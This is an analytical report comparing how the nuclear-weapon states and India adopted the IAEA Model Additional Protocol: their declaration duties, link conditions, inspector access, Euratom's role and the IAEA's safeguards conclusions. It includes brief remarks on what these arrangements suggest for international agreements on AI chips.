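Britain and France kept most of the Model Additional Protocol's categories, but usually only for activities that involve a non-nuclear-weapon state (the link condition). The United States instead adopted the whole Model Protocol and added a national security exclusion. Britain and France had much less need of one, because purely domestic work, civil or military, mostly stays out of their declarations. Neither has one, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*.

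The condition follows from the purpose of the two protocols. According to the *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the government said during the negotiations that it would accept a measure that either helped the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear activity in non-nuclear-weapon states or made safeguards work better at British facilities designated for inspection. Britain also adopted the principle that inspectors could visit any location the country had given information about.

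France had much the same aim. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Destot, 2016), a report to the National Assembly, explains that the IAEA uses French declarations to work out which technologies another state wants and how advanced its nuclear programme is. It adds that the agency is not interested in what France does on its own account.

### The same research with and without a German partner

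Suppose a laboratory is developing a stronger rotor for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Whether its government must declare the project depends mainly on who else takes part.

| Enrichment project | Does Britain declare it? | Does France declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| State-funded, no foreign partner | No | No |
| State-funded, American partner | No | No |
| State-funded, German partner | Yes | Yes |
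| Privately funded, German partner | It must make every reasonable effort to | It must make every reasonable effort to |
| Future state-funded work with no partner, in an approved national plan | In outline, as part of the plan | No |

If a German institute joins a British project, Britain has to include the project in the yearly update due on 15 May. ONR expects the entry to name the German partner and describe the work, its aims, progress, intended nuclear use and timetable. The entry should also cover whether the project uses nuclear material and roughly how much. The address has to be precise enough for inspectors to find the site, down to the building number if the work is at a nuclear facility.

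Under the full Model Additional Protocol, Germany declares its state-backed centrifuge research that uses no nuclear material, whether or not a British laboratory takes part. The IAEA can compare the two countries' entries for joint research, but the United Kingdom makes no entry for research that a British laboratory does alone.

The British condition covers research "for or in co-operation with, or otherwise relevant to" a non-nuclear-weapon state. The French text mentions only cooperation, although the French implementing bill defined this to include work done in another state's interest. The British phrase "otherwise relevant" could cover a lot, and Britain is the first to judge what it covers. Some British enrichment research probably meets the condition already, because Urenco, which runs Britain's enrichment plant, has Dutch and German as well as British owners. ONR, Britain's nuclear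 regulator, counts research funded by Urenco as government-funded.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats every country except the five nuclear-weapon states as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A project with an Indian partner therefore counts as involving a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though India has nuclear weapons.

### What each country kept

The British text now in force is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024). Destot reprints most of the French declaration rules and a French foreign ministry comparison of the protocol with the Model. The table uses the Model's numbering because both countries left out some categories and renumbered the rest. "NNWS" stands for non-nuclear-weapon state.

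| Model category | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) State-backed research | Work for, with or otherwise relevant to an NNWS | Work in cooperation with an NNWS |
| 2.a.(ii) Operating details | Facilities designated for inspection, by agreement | The same |
| 2.a.(iii) Buildings on nuclear sites | Omitted | Omitted |
| 2.a.(iv) Manufacturing listed in Annex I | Where it has links with fuel-cycle operations in an NNWS | Where it involves cooperation with people or companies in an NNWS |
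| 2.a.(v) Mines and concentration plants | Those producing for an NNWS | The same |
| 2.a.(vi) Less pure uranium and thorium | Trade with an NNWS above ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium | Trade with an NNWS |
| 2.a.(vii) Material exempt from safeguards | Material processed or used for an NNWS | Omitted |
| 2.a.(viii) Certain nuclear waste | Waste from, or due to go to, an NNWS | Trade with an NNWS outside Euratom |
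| 2.a.(ix) Equipment and non-nuclear material | Exports to an NNWS; imports from one on request | The same, but only for an NNWS outside Euratom |
| 2.a.(x) Ten-year plans | All approved plans for the civil fuel cycle | Approved plans for cooperation with an NNWS |
| 2.b.(i) Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | Work with or otherwise relevant to an NNWS | Work with an NNWS |
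| 2.b.(ii) Activities near nuclear sites | Omitted | Omitted |

Uribe and colleagues reported in 2009 that both countries omit site descriptions and activities near sites, and that France also omits exempt material, which the protocol texts confirm. The IAEA therefore gets no building-by-building account of Sellafield or La Hague, the two countries' big reprocessing sites, through these protocols.

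Under category (vi), both countries also omit their stocks of less pure uranium and thorium and declare only their trade in these materials. The 2009 comparison does not list this omission.

Omitting site descriptions makes sense given the purpose of the protocols, since a map of Sellafield would reveal little about secret work in another country. France's omission of exempt material is harder to justify. Britain kept the category for material that it processes or uses for a non-nuclear-weapon state, and France could have done the same.

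Britain and France declare some research that the Model Additional Protocol does not cover. The Model's research categories include only work without nuclear material, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement already covers the material. Britain and France have no such agreement, so they declare research linked to non-nuclear-weapon states whether or not it uses nuclear material. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has also agreed to tell the IAEA 180 days before certain waste leaves for a non-nuclear-weapon state, although the protocol requires such notice only before further processing.

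The ten-year plan is the main exception to the link condition. Britain must declare all its approved plans for the civil fuel cycle, including planned research, even if no other country is involved. These plans are general, but they give the IAEA some idea of how the British industry may develop. The French version covers only planned cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states.

Category (ii) serves the second British test, which is whether a measure makes existing safeguards work better. According to Destot, it lets the IAEA collect data remotely from French plants instead of sending inspectors. For example, France was working with the agency on using operators' data from enrichment plants in real time. Remote collection could save the agency money, but it does not reveal hidden activity elsewhere.

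### Where inspectors may go

Britain opens more places to complementary access than France does. Under the British protocol, inspectors may go anywhere in a facility designated for inspection, and to closed-down facilities that used to be designated. They may also visit the mines and concentration plants that Britain declares, and the places where it declares uranium, thorium, exempt material or waste.

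Britain must provide access to research laboratories, equipment factories and the places involved in imports it has confirmed, or make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way. France has the same duty, but only at its equivalents of these places. Its protocol gives inspectors no right of access to mines or waste stores as declared locations, so France does not fully follow the British principle of allowing access wherever it gives information.

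In both countries, the IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at any other place if this would help it detect undeclared activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state. If the samples don't resolve the matter, inspectors in Britain may look around and use radiation detectors. In France, they need the government's agreement to do anything beyond sampling. If either country cannot provide access, it can offer a neighbouring location or another solution.

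Britain and France allow visits for fewer reasons than the Model does. Under the Model, inspectors can visit a mine or waste store without any particular doubt about it. In Britain, they can visit only if there is a question about the declaration, an inconsistency in it, or a prospect of making safeguards work better at designated facilities. In France, only a question or an inconsistency justifies a visit.

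Uribe and colleagues list the British access articles as matching the Model, as does a separate French foreign ministry comparison that Destot reprints. Both correctly identify the articles Britain kept, but the current text changes the purpose of the visits. The comparisons cover the earlier British protocol, so the change could be recent, but it is probably older because the wording closely follows the two tests Britain announced during the negotiations.

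Britain kept the Model's notice periods. France left out the two-hour rule for inspectors who are already on a site, so it always gets at least 24 hours' notice. By January 2016, the IAEA had not made any visits in France under the protocol. French officials had held practice visits in 2008, 2010 and 2014, the last at the Cadarache research centre.

Both countries may use managed access on the same three grounds as in the Model, provided that the IAEA can still resolve its question about the declaration. The French implementing bill added two grounds that the protocol does not list separately, the interests of national defence and personal privacy. The difference may rarely matter, because managed access already protects information that could help someone build a bomb, which would usually include defence secrets about nuclear weapons. But if France used the wider wording to keep inspectors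 away from something else, the IAEA would have good reason to object.

The two countries also differ on wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a large area instead of at one location. Britain accepts it where it would help the IAEA detect undeclared activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state, but the IAEA's Board must first approve the method and the procedures. France's protocol has no article on it. The omission probably makes little difference to the IAEA, since samples taken in France are unlikely to contain traces of a secret plant in another country.

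### Euratom's part, and Britain's departure

France, Euratom and the IAEA are parties to the French protocol. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was created by a 1957 treaty and has its own safeguards system. In France, its inspectors check that civil nuclear material is used as its holders declared, but they do not cover defence material. Euratom already collects accounts of ores and nuclear material, so it made sense for it to report on these to the IAEA.

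The French protocol divides the declarations between Euratom and France. Euratom declares mines, concentration plants and trade in less pure uranium and thorium. France declares research, manufacturing, equipment exports, operating details and plans for cooperation. It also declares the waste trade, with Euratom's help where necessary.

Euratom membership affects both what France declares and who reports it. Under Article 2, France includes an export of centrifuge parts to Brazil in a quarterly declaration, but not an export to Germany, because Germany belongs to Euratom. The French protocol also has an annex on cooperation between the IAEA and Euratom. Uribe and colleagues explain that the matching annex for the other Euratom members clarifies who reports transfers, so Article 2 alone may not show everything the IAEA receives. The exception for Euratom members does not cover research, so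 the German partner in the earlier example brings the project into the French declaration.

Britain had a similar three-party arrangement from 30 April 2004. To prepare for leaving Euratom, it signed a new safeguards agreement and protocol with the IAEA alone on 7 June 2018. The old agreement ended at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, according to the IAEA, and the new agreement and its protocol, INFCIRC/951/Add.1, took effect at the same moment.

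Euratom no longer has any role in Britain's declaration. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now Britain's safeguards regulator, compiles all of it. ONR uses information it already holds to prepare the entries on mines, uranium and thorium trade, and exempt material, all of which Uribe and colleagues list as Euratom's responsibility under the earlier arrangement. Britain's current export rules also make no exception for Euratom members, so Britain has to report any listed equipment it ships to Germany.

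The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says the new protocol gives inspectors more extensive opportunities and specifies more precisely which quantities Britain must report, but it does not identify the relevant clauses. The new protocol has the same omissions and the same rule on wide-area sampling that Uribe and colleagues found in the 2004 protocol, and it keeps the link condition. On this evidence, it mainly replaced Euratom's part and did not greatly widen what Britain declares.

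### How well the narrower duty fits its aim

The link condition selects roughly the right information for detecting secret work in other countries. The IAEA might learn a great deal about another country from a British shipment of centrifuge parts, but it would learn almost nothing from an abandoned American uranium mine. Linked activities are also easier to check, because the foreign partner's government may have to declare its side of the project. If Germany reports joint work that Britain has left out, the IAEA can ask Britain about it, and Britain, unlike the United States, has no national security exclusion to rely on in its answer.

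On paper, however, the American declaration covers the same exports and joint projects as the British and French ones, along with domestic work that the IAEA is free to ignore, so it is no worse for detection. The narrower British and French duties fit the aim better because they waste less effort.

Limiting declarations to work with foreign partners also saves less work than it appears to, because officials have to search widely to find out who has such a partner. French authorities contact 315 organisations every year, including power companies, universities and manufacturers, and by 2016 they had contacted 1,949 at least once. The declarations for 2013 covered 133 research and cooperation programmes, a substantial number even though most purely French work was left out.

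A weakness of the link condition is that a government can declare only the links it knows about. If engineers at a British firm secretly helped a foreign weapons programme, the firm would be unlikely to report it, and the IAEA might have no earlier record of the firm's work. A full declaration could at least have told the agency that the firm made centrifuge parts. Destot thinks people building a secret programme might look for pieces of it in countries such as France. But he warns against overestimating what the French protocol adds, because France already controls nuclear exports and cooperation closely. His assessment seems fair, since the protocol is meant to supplement other sources.

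The American approach shares the burden more equally. Uribe and colleagues argue that the more fully the nuclear-weapon states adopt the Model, the better they show other countries that its rules are necessary and practical. A German company has to take part in its country's full declaration, but a British competitor can stay out of Britain's by working alone or by choosing an American partner over a German one. The paperwork is a small burden, but it falls on cooperation with the countries that complained about unfair treatment.

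Euratom reduces the inequality for France by subjecting French operators to a good deal of international inspection despite the narrow protocol. In 2014, Euratom carried out 304 inspections in France, taking 1,416 person-days, while the IAEA carried out 19, taking 111 person-days. These inspections concern nuclear material, though, and do not make up for the missing declarations of domestic research and equipment manufacture.

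Destot told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that France had accepted more demanding commitments than comparable countries. That is true compared with Russia and China, which have link conditions but no complementary access, but not compared with Britain or the United States. Of the two protocols with a link condition and inspections, the British one is better designed because it covers nearly everything the French one does, keeps exempt material and lets inspectors into more of the places it covers.

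Any link condition suits an agreement that is mainly about what other countries do. In AI, it might work for tracking where the leading powers send their chips and technical help. It would be a poor choice for an agreement that also limited how those powers trained their own models, because they could do much of that work at home without a foreign partner and would not have to declare it.

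## Russia and China: declarations about foreign dealings, without inspection

Russia and China declare their nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, much as Britain and France do, but they do not let inspectors check the declarations on site. Their protocols omit Articles 4 to 9 of the Model Additional Protocol, which contain all its rules on complementary access, managed access and wide-area sampling. If the IAEA doubts a Russian or Chinese declaration, it can question the government, but it has no right under the protocol to visit the factory or laboratory concerned.

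China signed its protocol (INFCIRC/369/Add.1) on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002, before any of the other four nuclear-weapon states. Russia signed its protocol (INFCIRC/327/Add.1) on 22 March 2000. The State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, did not ratify it until 2 October 2007, and it entered into force two weeks later.

### What each country kept

The table below follows the Russian text (IAEA, *Дополнительный протокол между Российской Федерацией и Международным агентством по атомной энергии*) and the Chinese text (IAEA, *中华人民共和国和国际原子能机构关于在中国实施保障的协定的附加议定书*, 2002). It uses the Model's numbering, and "NNWS" means non-nuclear-weapon state.

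| Model category | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) State-backed research | Work for or with an NNWS that uses no nuclear material | Work for or with an NNWS, with or without nuclear material: planned work as part of the ten-year plans, anything else only on request |
| 2.a.(ii) Operating details | Facilities that the IAEA has selected under the voluntary offer, by agreement | Omitted |
| 2.a.(iii) Buildings on nuclear sites | Omitted | Omitted |
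| 2.a.(iv) Manufacturing listed in Annex I | Work for or with an NNWS | The same |
| 2.a.(v) Mines and concentration plants | Those producing for an NNWS | The same |
| 2.a.(vi) Less pure uranium and thorium | Trade with an NNWS for non-nuclear use, above ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium a year | Trade with an NNWS above the same amounts, whatever the intended use |
| 2.a.(vii) Material exempt from safeguards | Omitted | Material processed for an NNWS or for its use |
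| 2.a.(viii) Certain nuclear waste | Exports to an NNWS | Exports to an NNWS and imports from one |
| 2.a.(ix) Equipment and non-nuclear material | Exports to an NNWS; confirmation of imports from one on request | Exports to an NNWS; every reasonable effort to confirm an NNWS's report on request |
| 2.a.(x) Ten-year plans | Omitted | Approved plans for cooperation with an NNWS, including planned research |
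| 2.b.(i) Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | Every reasonable effort to declare work for or with an NNWS | As for state-backed research |
| 2.b.(ii) Activities near nuclear sites | Omitted | Omitted |

Only Russia's category (ii) is free of the link condition. The category may have meant little at first, since Uribe and colleagues found in 2009 that the IAEA was not applying safeguards at any facility in Russia. China had more use for the category but left it out. In a 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, China said that nine of its facilities were under safeguards.

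The omissions in the table match those that Uribe and colleagues list, except on one point. They write that China left out category (ix), which would let the IAEA ask it to confirm imports. But China must declare every export of listed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and confirmation is covered separately in Article 2.4. Under that article, if the IAEA specifically asks, China must make every reasonable effort to confirm what a non-nuclear-weapon state has reported, so that the agency can resolve an inconsistency. Russia must provide the confirmation, but only for equipment and non-nuclear material that it has imported. China's weaker duty extends to anything a non-nuclear-weapon state has told the IAEA, which could include joint research or a purchase from a Chinese company.

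China declares planned joint research in its approved ten-year cooperation plans, which it updates every year. The plans are general, so the IAEA has to ask for details of the work and for any research outside the plans. The request does not have to name a project, so the agency could ask every year for all fuel-cycle research that China does for or with non-nuclear-weapon states. China would have 60 days to answer. Its answer should cover more than Russia's yearly declaration, because it includes work with nuclear material.

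Neither protocol defines "non-nuclear-weapon state". Britain's regulator applies the term to every country except the five nuclear-weapon states, so it includes India. If Russia and China read it the same way, Russia has to declare the reactor equipment it sells to India, and China has to declare what it sells to Pakistan. If they instead took the term to mean a country without nuclear weapons, they could leave out these sales, which go to some of their most important nuclear customers.

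Both countries also kept the Model's articles on approving inspectors and giving them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Although the protocols don't provide for visits, inspectors need visas for work under the voluntary offers. Russia kept the Model's Article 10, so the IAEA has to report back on any questions it has raised and send Russia its conclusions every year. China dropped that article and so gave up its right to receive this information.

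### Russia's exception for security and national interests

Article 1 of the Russian protocol commits Russia to apply it except where doing so could harm Russia's security or national interests. China's protocol has no such clause.

The Russian clause is looser than the American national security exclusion, which requires "direct" national security significance. It requires only possible harm to national interests, which can include good relations with a customer or the price of a reactor. The clause doesn't specify who decides, but in practice Russia will, since nobody else could judge its national interests.

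The two clauses also protect different things. The United States declares its whole civil industry and uses the exclusion mainly to keep inspectors away from defence work at home. Russia has already left out its domestic work and admits no inspectors under the protocol, so its exception covers almost nothing except dealings with other countries, which are the reason for having the protocol. If Russia used the exception for a sensitive sale, it would withhold the kind of information the IAEA wants from it, whereas the agency loses very little if the United States hides a building at a weapons laboratory. Russia does not have to tell the IAEA that it has used the exception, so the clause lacks the openness that might make an exception preferable to a false declaration.

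### Checking an export from both ends

Without inspections, the IAEA has to check a Russian or Chinese declaration against other information, above all what the other country in the deal reports. Suppose a Russian company ships 60 reactor control rods to a non-nuclear-weapon state on 10 February. Control rods are on the Annex II equipment list, so Russia has to declare them.

The company first reports the shipment to IPPE, a nuclear research institute in Obninsk that belongs to the state corporation Rosatom. Under IPPE's guide for exporters, *Рекомендации по заполнению электронной формы уведомлений* (2023), a company licensed to export such equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state must notify the institute within ten days of shipment, on a standard spreadsheet. The institute collects the notices for the national declaration, which Rosatom sends to the IAEA in Vienna. Companies report on research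 and manufacturing once a year, by 1 April, about six weeks before Russia's own deadline of 15 May.

Russia declares equipment exports quarterly, within 60 days of each quarter's end, so the IAEA should know about the 60 rods by 30 May. The entry lists the equipment, the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer is expected to use it. On 10 June the agency asks the importing country to confirm the delivery. If that country has a full Additional Protocol, it must reply within 60 days, by 9 August. It replies that it received 50 rods.

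The IAEA now has a discrepancy of ten rods, and most of the possible explanations are harmless. The ten rods may have been shipped separately and arrived after the importer did its count. According to IPPE, Russian exporters customarily give the date on the customs declaration, which may differ from the arrival date. The buyer may also have returned the rods as defective. Or they may have gone to a reactor that the importing government has not declared. The agency can ask both governments to explain, although Russia has to clarify its declaration only as far as is relevant to safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state, as it clearly is here. The agency can also ask to visit the place in the importing country where the rods were supposed to go. It has no right to visit the Russian factory and look through the shipping records.

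The check works much less well when the exporter under-reports. If Russia declares only 50 of the 60 rods, the IAEA asks the importer about 50, and the importer can truthfully confirm that it received them. The agency has no reason to ask about the other ten unless the importer volunteers the higher figure or the agency hears about them elsewhere. Two governments that want to hide a sale can leave it out of their declarations. The method mainly catches an importer that conceals something its supplier has honestly reported. That is still useful, because a secret weapons programme is more likely to deceive its suppliers than to have their governments' help. The method would apply equally to shipments of AI accelerators, provided that importing countries had a duty to answer.

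A shipment also has to be on the list. The Board agreed the equipment list on 24 February 1993 for a voluntary reporting scheme and later amended it, according to a note at the head of IPPE's *Перечень согласованного оборудования и неядерного материала для отчетности об экспорте и импорте*, the Russian version of Annex II. The institute's 2023 guide explains that nobody has updated Annex II since its publication, while Russia's export control list has grown. As a result, Russian companies do not report six kinds of equipment under this category, although they are on the control list:

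- internal parts of reactors
- heat exchangers
- instruments that detect and measure neutrons
- external thermal shields
- complete systems for enriching heavy water, and their columns
- systems for converting uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride

Most of these are used in ordinary power stations. The last is more worrying, because uranium tetrachloride is the feed material for electromagnetic enrichment, the method on which Iraq spent much of its effort before 1991. This gap is not specific to Russia, since the Model has the same annex. The Board could close it without new ratification by amending the list on the advice of an expert group, and the change would take effect four months later. Drafters of an AI agreement would need to plan for quicker revision, because a list of chips would go out of date much faster than a list of reactor parts.

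### Does the information repeat what importers report?

Uribe and colleagues argue that much of what Russia and China declare may be redundant, because the IAEA also receives the same information from any non-nuclear-weapon state that has an Additional Protocol. They conclude that the two countries' statement of cooperation does more for non-proliferation than the information itself.

Whether this is right depends on what the other country has to report without being asked.

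| What Russia or China declares | Partner with a full protocol | Partner with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that it exports to the partner | Confirms it if the IAEA asks | No duty to confirm |
| More than ten tonnes of less pure uranium, sold for non-nuclear use | Reports the import yearly | No duty to report |
| State-backed joint research without nuclear material | Declares its own part yearly | No duty to report |
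| A factory in Russia or China making listed equipment for the partner | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| A mine in Russia or China producing uranium for the partner | No duty to report | No duty to report |

The criticism is right about joint research and large uranium purchases, where the IAEA should receive two reports of the same thing, but wrong about equipment exports, which are probably the most valuable category. Under the Model, an importing country does not report the equipment it buys and only confirms what another state has already told the IAEA. Without the exporter's declaration, the agency would not have known to ask about the delivery of control rods in the example.

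The last two rows contain information that the partner might not have, such as how much a Russian mine produces for it each year or how many centrifuge rotors a factory can make. This information is less useful for finding a diverted shipment, but it helps the agency judge how much a country could be buying.

Even a report that duplicates another has some value, because the two can be compared. Uribe and colleagues recognise this when they write that Russia's declarations will confirm information about transfers and joint work. A second report adds little, however, about a research project in a country such as Germany, which has an open nuclear programme that the IAEA visits regularly.

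The most important case is a sale to an importer without a protocol. The importer still has to account for nuclear material and give the IAEA the design of any new facility, but it has no duty to confirm that it received 60 control rods or to say where they are. The agency may ask anyway, and the importer may decline. The Russian or Chinese declaration then duplicates no importer report and may be the only official record of the sale. It is also much harder to check, because the IAEA has no second figure to compare it with and no complementary access in either country. The most informative declarations therefore tend to be the hardest to verify, and the IAEA has to take them largely on trust.

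### Why Russia and China stopped there

In the 1996 negotiations, Russia argued that monitoring the vast number of nuclear facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states would be enormously expensive. This is a good argument against applying full safeguards to all of them, but it does little to justify refusing complementary access, under which the IAEA can choose a few places to visit and need not visit any. The United States expected only about one extra visit a month, and France went more than a decade without any.

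The argument is stronger if it concerns Russia's own costs. American agencies expected preparing for inspections to cost far more than the inspections themselves, and Russia has many sites where civil and military work are close together. Uribe and colleagues point out that by leaving out inspectors' access, Russia avoids preparing its nuclear installations for foreign visitors.

In a statement of 3 July 1998, Russia said it would apply the protocol to nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, to Russian nuclear material in other countries, and to fuel-cycle cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states that matters for non-proliferation. Most of the final text covers the first and third of these, and it has no separate category for Russian material abroad. Russia also holds that states should be free to decide whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, according to Hiroshima for Global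 Peace, a Japanese disarmament project that scores countries' nuclear policies. Its position is therefore more consistent than it first appears, since it does not demand a protocol from others. But a non-nuclear-weapon state that decides to have one must accept the whole Model Additional Protocol, which Russia did not have to do.

China's protocol grew out of notices it was already sending. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991) summarises a letter of 15 November 1991 in which China, not yet a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, offered to report its trade in nuclear material to assist the agency's safeguards work. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), the offer covered trade with non-nuclear-weapon states in amounts over one effective kilogram, equivalent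 to 400 kilograms for uranium enriched to 5%. In July 1993 China committed to reporting all its imports and exports of nuclear material, as well as its exports of nuclear equipment and related non-nuclear material.

For equipment exports, the protocol mainly turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, which matters because a government can stop sending voluntary notices whenever its relations with the IAEA worsen. The new information it required covered manufacturing, mines, exempt material, waste, research and future cooperation. Like the notices, all of it concerns China's role as a supplier or partner.

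China still prefers to decide for itself how open to be. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's report to that year's treaty review conference, argues that nuclear-weapon states should increase transparency gradually and voluntarily, in light of their own security. The passage concerns nuclear arsenals, so it is only indirect evidence of why China limited its safeguards declarations. The same report calls it unfair to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage, because China's arsenal is much smaller, and says the states with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility". China is therefore willing to make disarmament duties depend on the size of a state's arsenal, but it wants transparency about arsenals to remain voluntary.

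### India's protocol

India's Additional Protocol, in force since 25 July 2014, follows a similar pattern outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined the treaty, and it tested its first nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. It rejected the new measures in 1995, but in July 2005 it promised the United States that it would conclude a protocol for its civil facilities in return for American help in reopening international nuclear trade. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, exempted India from the rule that buyers must have comprehensive safeguards. India signed its protocol in May 2009.

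India's protocol deals mainly with exports and allows no complementary access. It is narrower than the Russian and Chinese protocols because it leaves out fuel-cycle research, which both of them cover in some form. The foreword to the Model lets states in India's position choose their own measures.

An Indian report of an equipment sale is as useful to the IAEA as a Russian or Chinese one, and before 2014 no protocol required India to send it. But India received access to foreign reactors and uranium in a bargain that included a very short declaration, while countries that had given up nuclear weapons were accepting the full Model Additional Protocol. Although the treaty's cutoff date kept India from becoming a sixth nuclear-weapon state, India negotiated declaration duties even lighter than those of the five.

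## What the five protocols have delivered and why other states object

All five nuclear-weapon states report their nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states (NNWS) to the IAEA, but they differ widely in how much domestic work they report and how much inspection they accept. The table shows how many of the Model Additional Protocol's twelve items each state kept, whether in full or in narrowed form.

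| State | Items kept | Link condition | Security exclusion | Inspection under the protocol | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | None | Activities of direct national security significance | As in the Model, outside the exclusion | Set an example and help the IAEA find undeclared activity in NNWS |
| United Kingdom | 10 | All but operating details and ten-year plans | None | Limited | Help find undeclared activity in NNWS and improve safeguards at designated British facilities |
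| France | 9 | All but operating details | None | More limited than in Britain | Show the IAEA which technologies other states want and how advanced they are |
| Russia | 8 | All but operating details | Anything that could harm Russia's security or national interests | None | Report exports and cooperation that matter for non-proliferation |
| China | 9 | All items | None | None | Assist the IAEA's safeguards work, as with its earlier trade notices |

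Seven items appear in all five protocols: state-backed research, private research on enrichment and similar processes, manufacturing, mines, trade in less pure uranium and thorium, waste, and equipment exports. If a company in any of the five states ships centrifuge parts to Brazil, its government should therefore tell the IAEA, unless it invokes a security exclusion. Only the United States describes the buildings on its nuclear sites or the activities near them.

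The number of items is a poor guide to how open a state is. China's protocol keeps as many items as France's but gives inspectors no access.

### What the IAEA concludes about the five

The IAEA publishes yearly conclusions about the states where it applies safeguards. How much it can conclude depends largely on what each state's agreements allow it to check. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, with these results:

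| Group of states | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
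| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Safeguarded material, facilities and other items stayed in peaceful activities |
| States with an outdated arrangement for small quantities of material | 15 | None |

The IAEA calls the finding in the first row the broader conclusion. To reach it, the agency has to check what the state declared and evaluate whether there is undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in the country. A protocol makes the conclusion possible but does not guarantee it. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Morocco for the first time in 2024, while 61 other states with the same two agreements were still waiting. In June 2026 the European Union put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75 again, with 63 waiting.

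The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is much weaker. It covers only the plants where the agency applied safeguards, and it allows for withdrawals. If one of the five gave proper notice and moved uranium from a safeguarded store to a weapons plant, the agency could still issue the same conclusion for that year. Hiroshima Prefecture's (2026) yearly survey of countries' nuclear policies quotes the agency's evidence for 2024, which was that it had found no sign of material leaving safeguards without being declared. The agency did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in these countries, where such material is lawful.

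The five states' Additional Protocols do not improve this conclusion either, since it concerns only the voluntary offer agreements. A non-nuclear-weapon state, by contrast, can move from the second kind of finding to the first by bringing a protocol into force. The United States accepted the whole Model Additional Protocol and receives the same conclusion as China, which allows no visits under its protocol. Any benefit from the five protocols must come from what they help the IAEA learn about other countries, and an outsider cannot separate that from what the IAEA learns through inspections, satellite images and those countries' own declarations.

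An AI agreement that gave its leading powers lighter duties would have the same problem, because its inspectors would have to publish their weakest findings about the countries with the most computing power.

### Ten facilities in five countries

In 2024 only ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima Prefecture:

- France (3): one plant each for enrichment, reprocessing and making fuel
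- United Kingdom (3): two stores and an enrichment plant
- China (2): an enrichment plant and a power reactor
- United States (1): a store
- Russia (1): a store

The worldwide total under safeguards was 1,388, though this also includes smaller places that hold nuclear material. India had 16 facilities under safeguards, more than the five nuclear-weapon states combined, and Pakistan had ten. India's and Pakistan's agreements put particular plants under safeguards, whereas a voluntary offer gives the IAEA a list of facilities from which it may choose very few. The numbers in the five nuclear-weapon states have not been growing. Hiroshima for Global Peace reported that China had three facilities under safeguards in 2019, including a research reactor.

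In 2024, France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection, and the agency selected three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium. Inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 person-days there, a little over half the 2014 figure. The IAEA spent 14,777 days in the field worldwide in 2024, so France accounted for well under 1%, even if the two counts differ slightly in method. Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections for 2024. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in each of the five nuclear-weapon states.

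In France, at least, the small number of inspected plants is due more to the IAEA's priorities than to any government refusal. Critics who cite the low totals as proof of bad faith are therefore partly mistaken. They have a stronger case against the terms of the protocols, which the five nuclear-weapon states chose themselves.

### Did the five bring other states in?

One of the main reasons the five took part was to help persuade other states to accept protocols. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had protocols in force in June 2025, up from 124 at the end of 2014. Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements. Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2026) reports that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol by June 2026.

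Germany and Japan, two important countries, had tied their acceptance of the Model Additional Protocol to commitments from the five nuclear-weapon states. The negotiating record therefore supports the narrower claim that those commitments probably helped to win over both countries and get the Model adopted.

Even for Japan, the nuclear-weapon states' promise to accept protocols seems to have mattered more than its fulfilment. Shimizu said that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for Japan every year since 2004, which required Japan to have a protocol in force. Russia's protocol took effect only in 2007 and the American one in 2009, so Japan accepted inspections years before it could see how either country would carry out its side.

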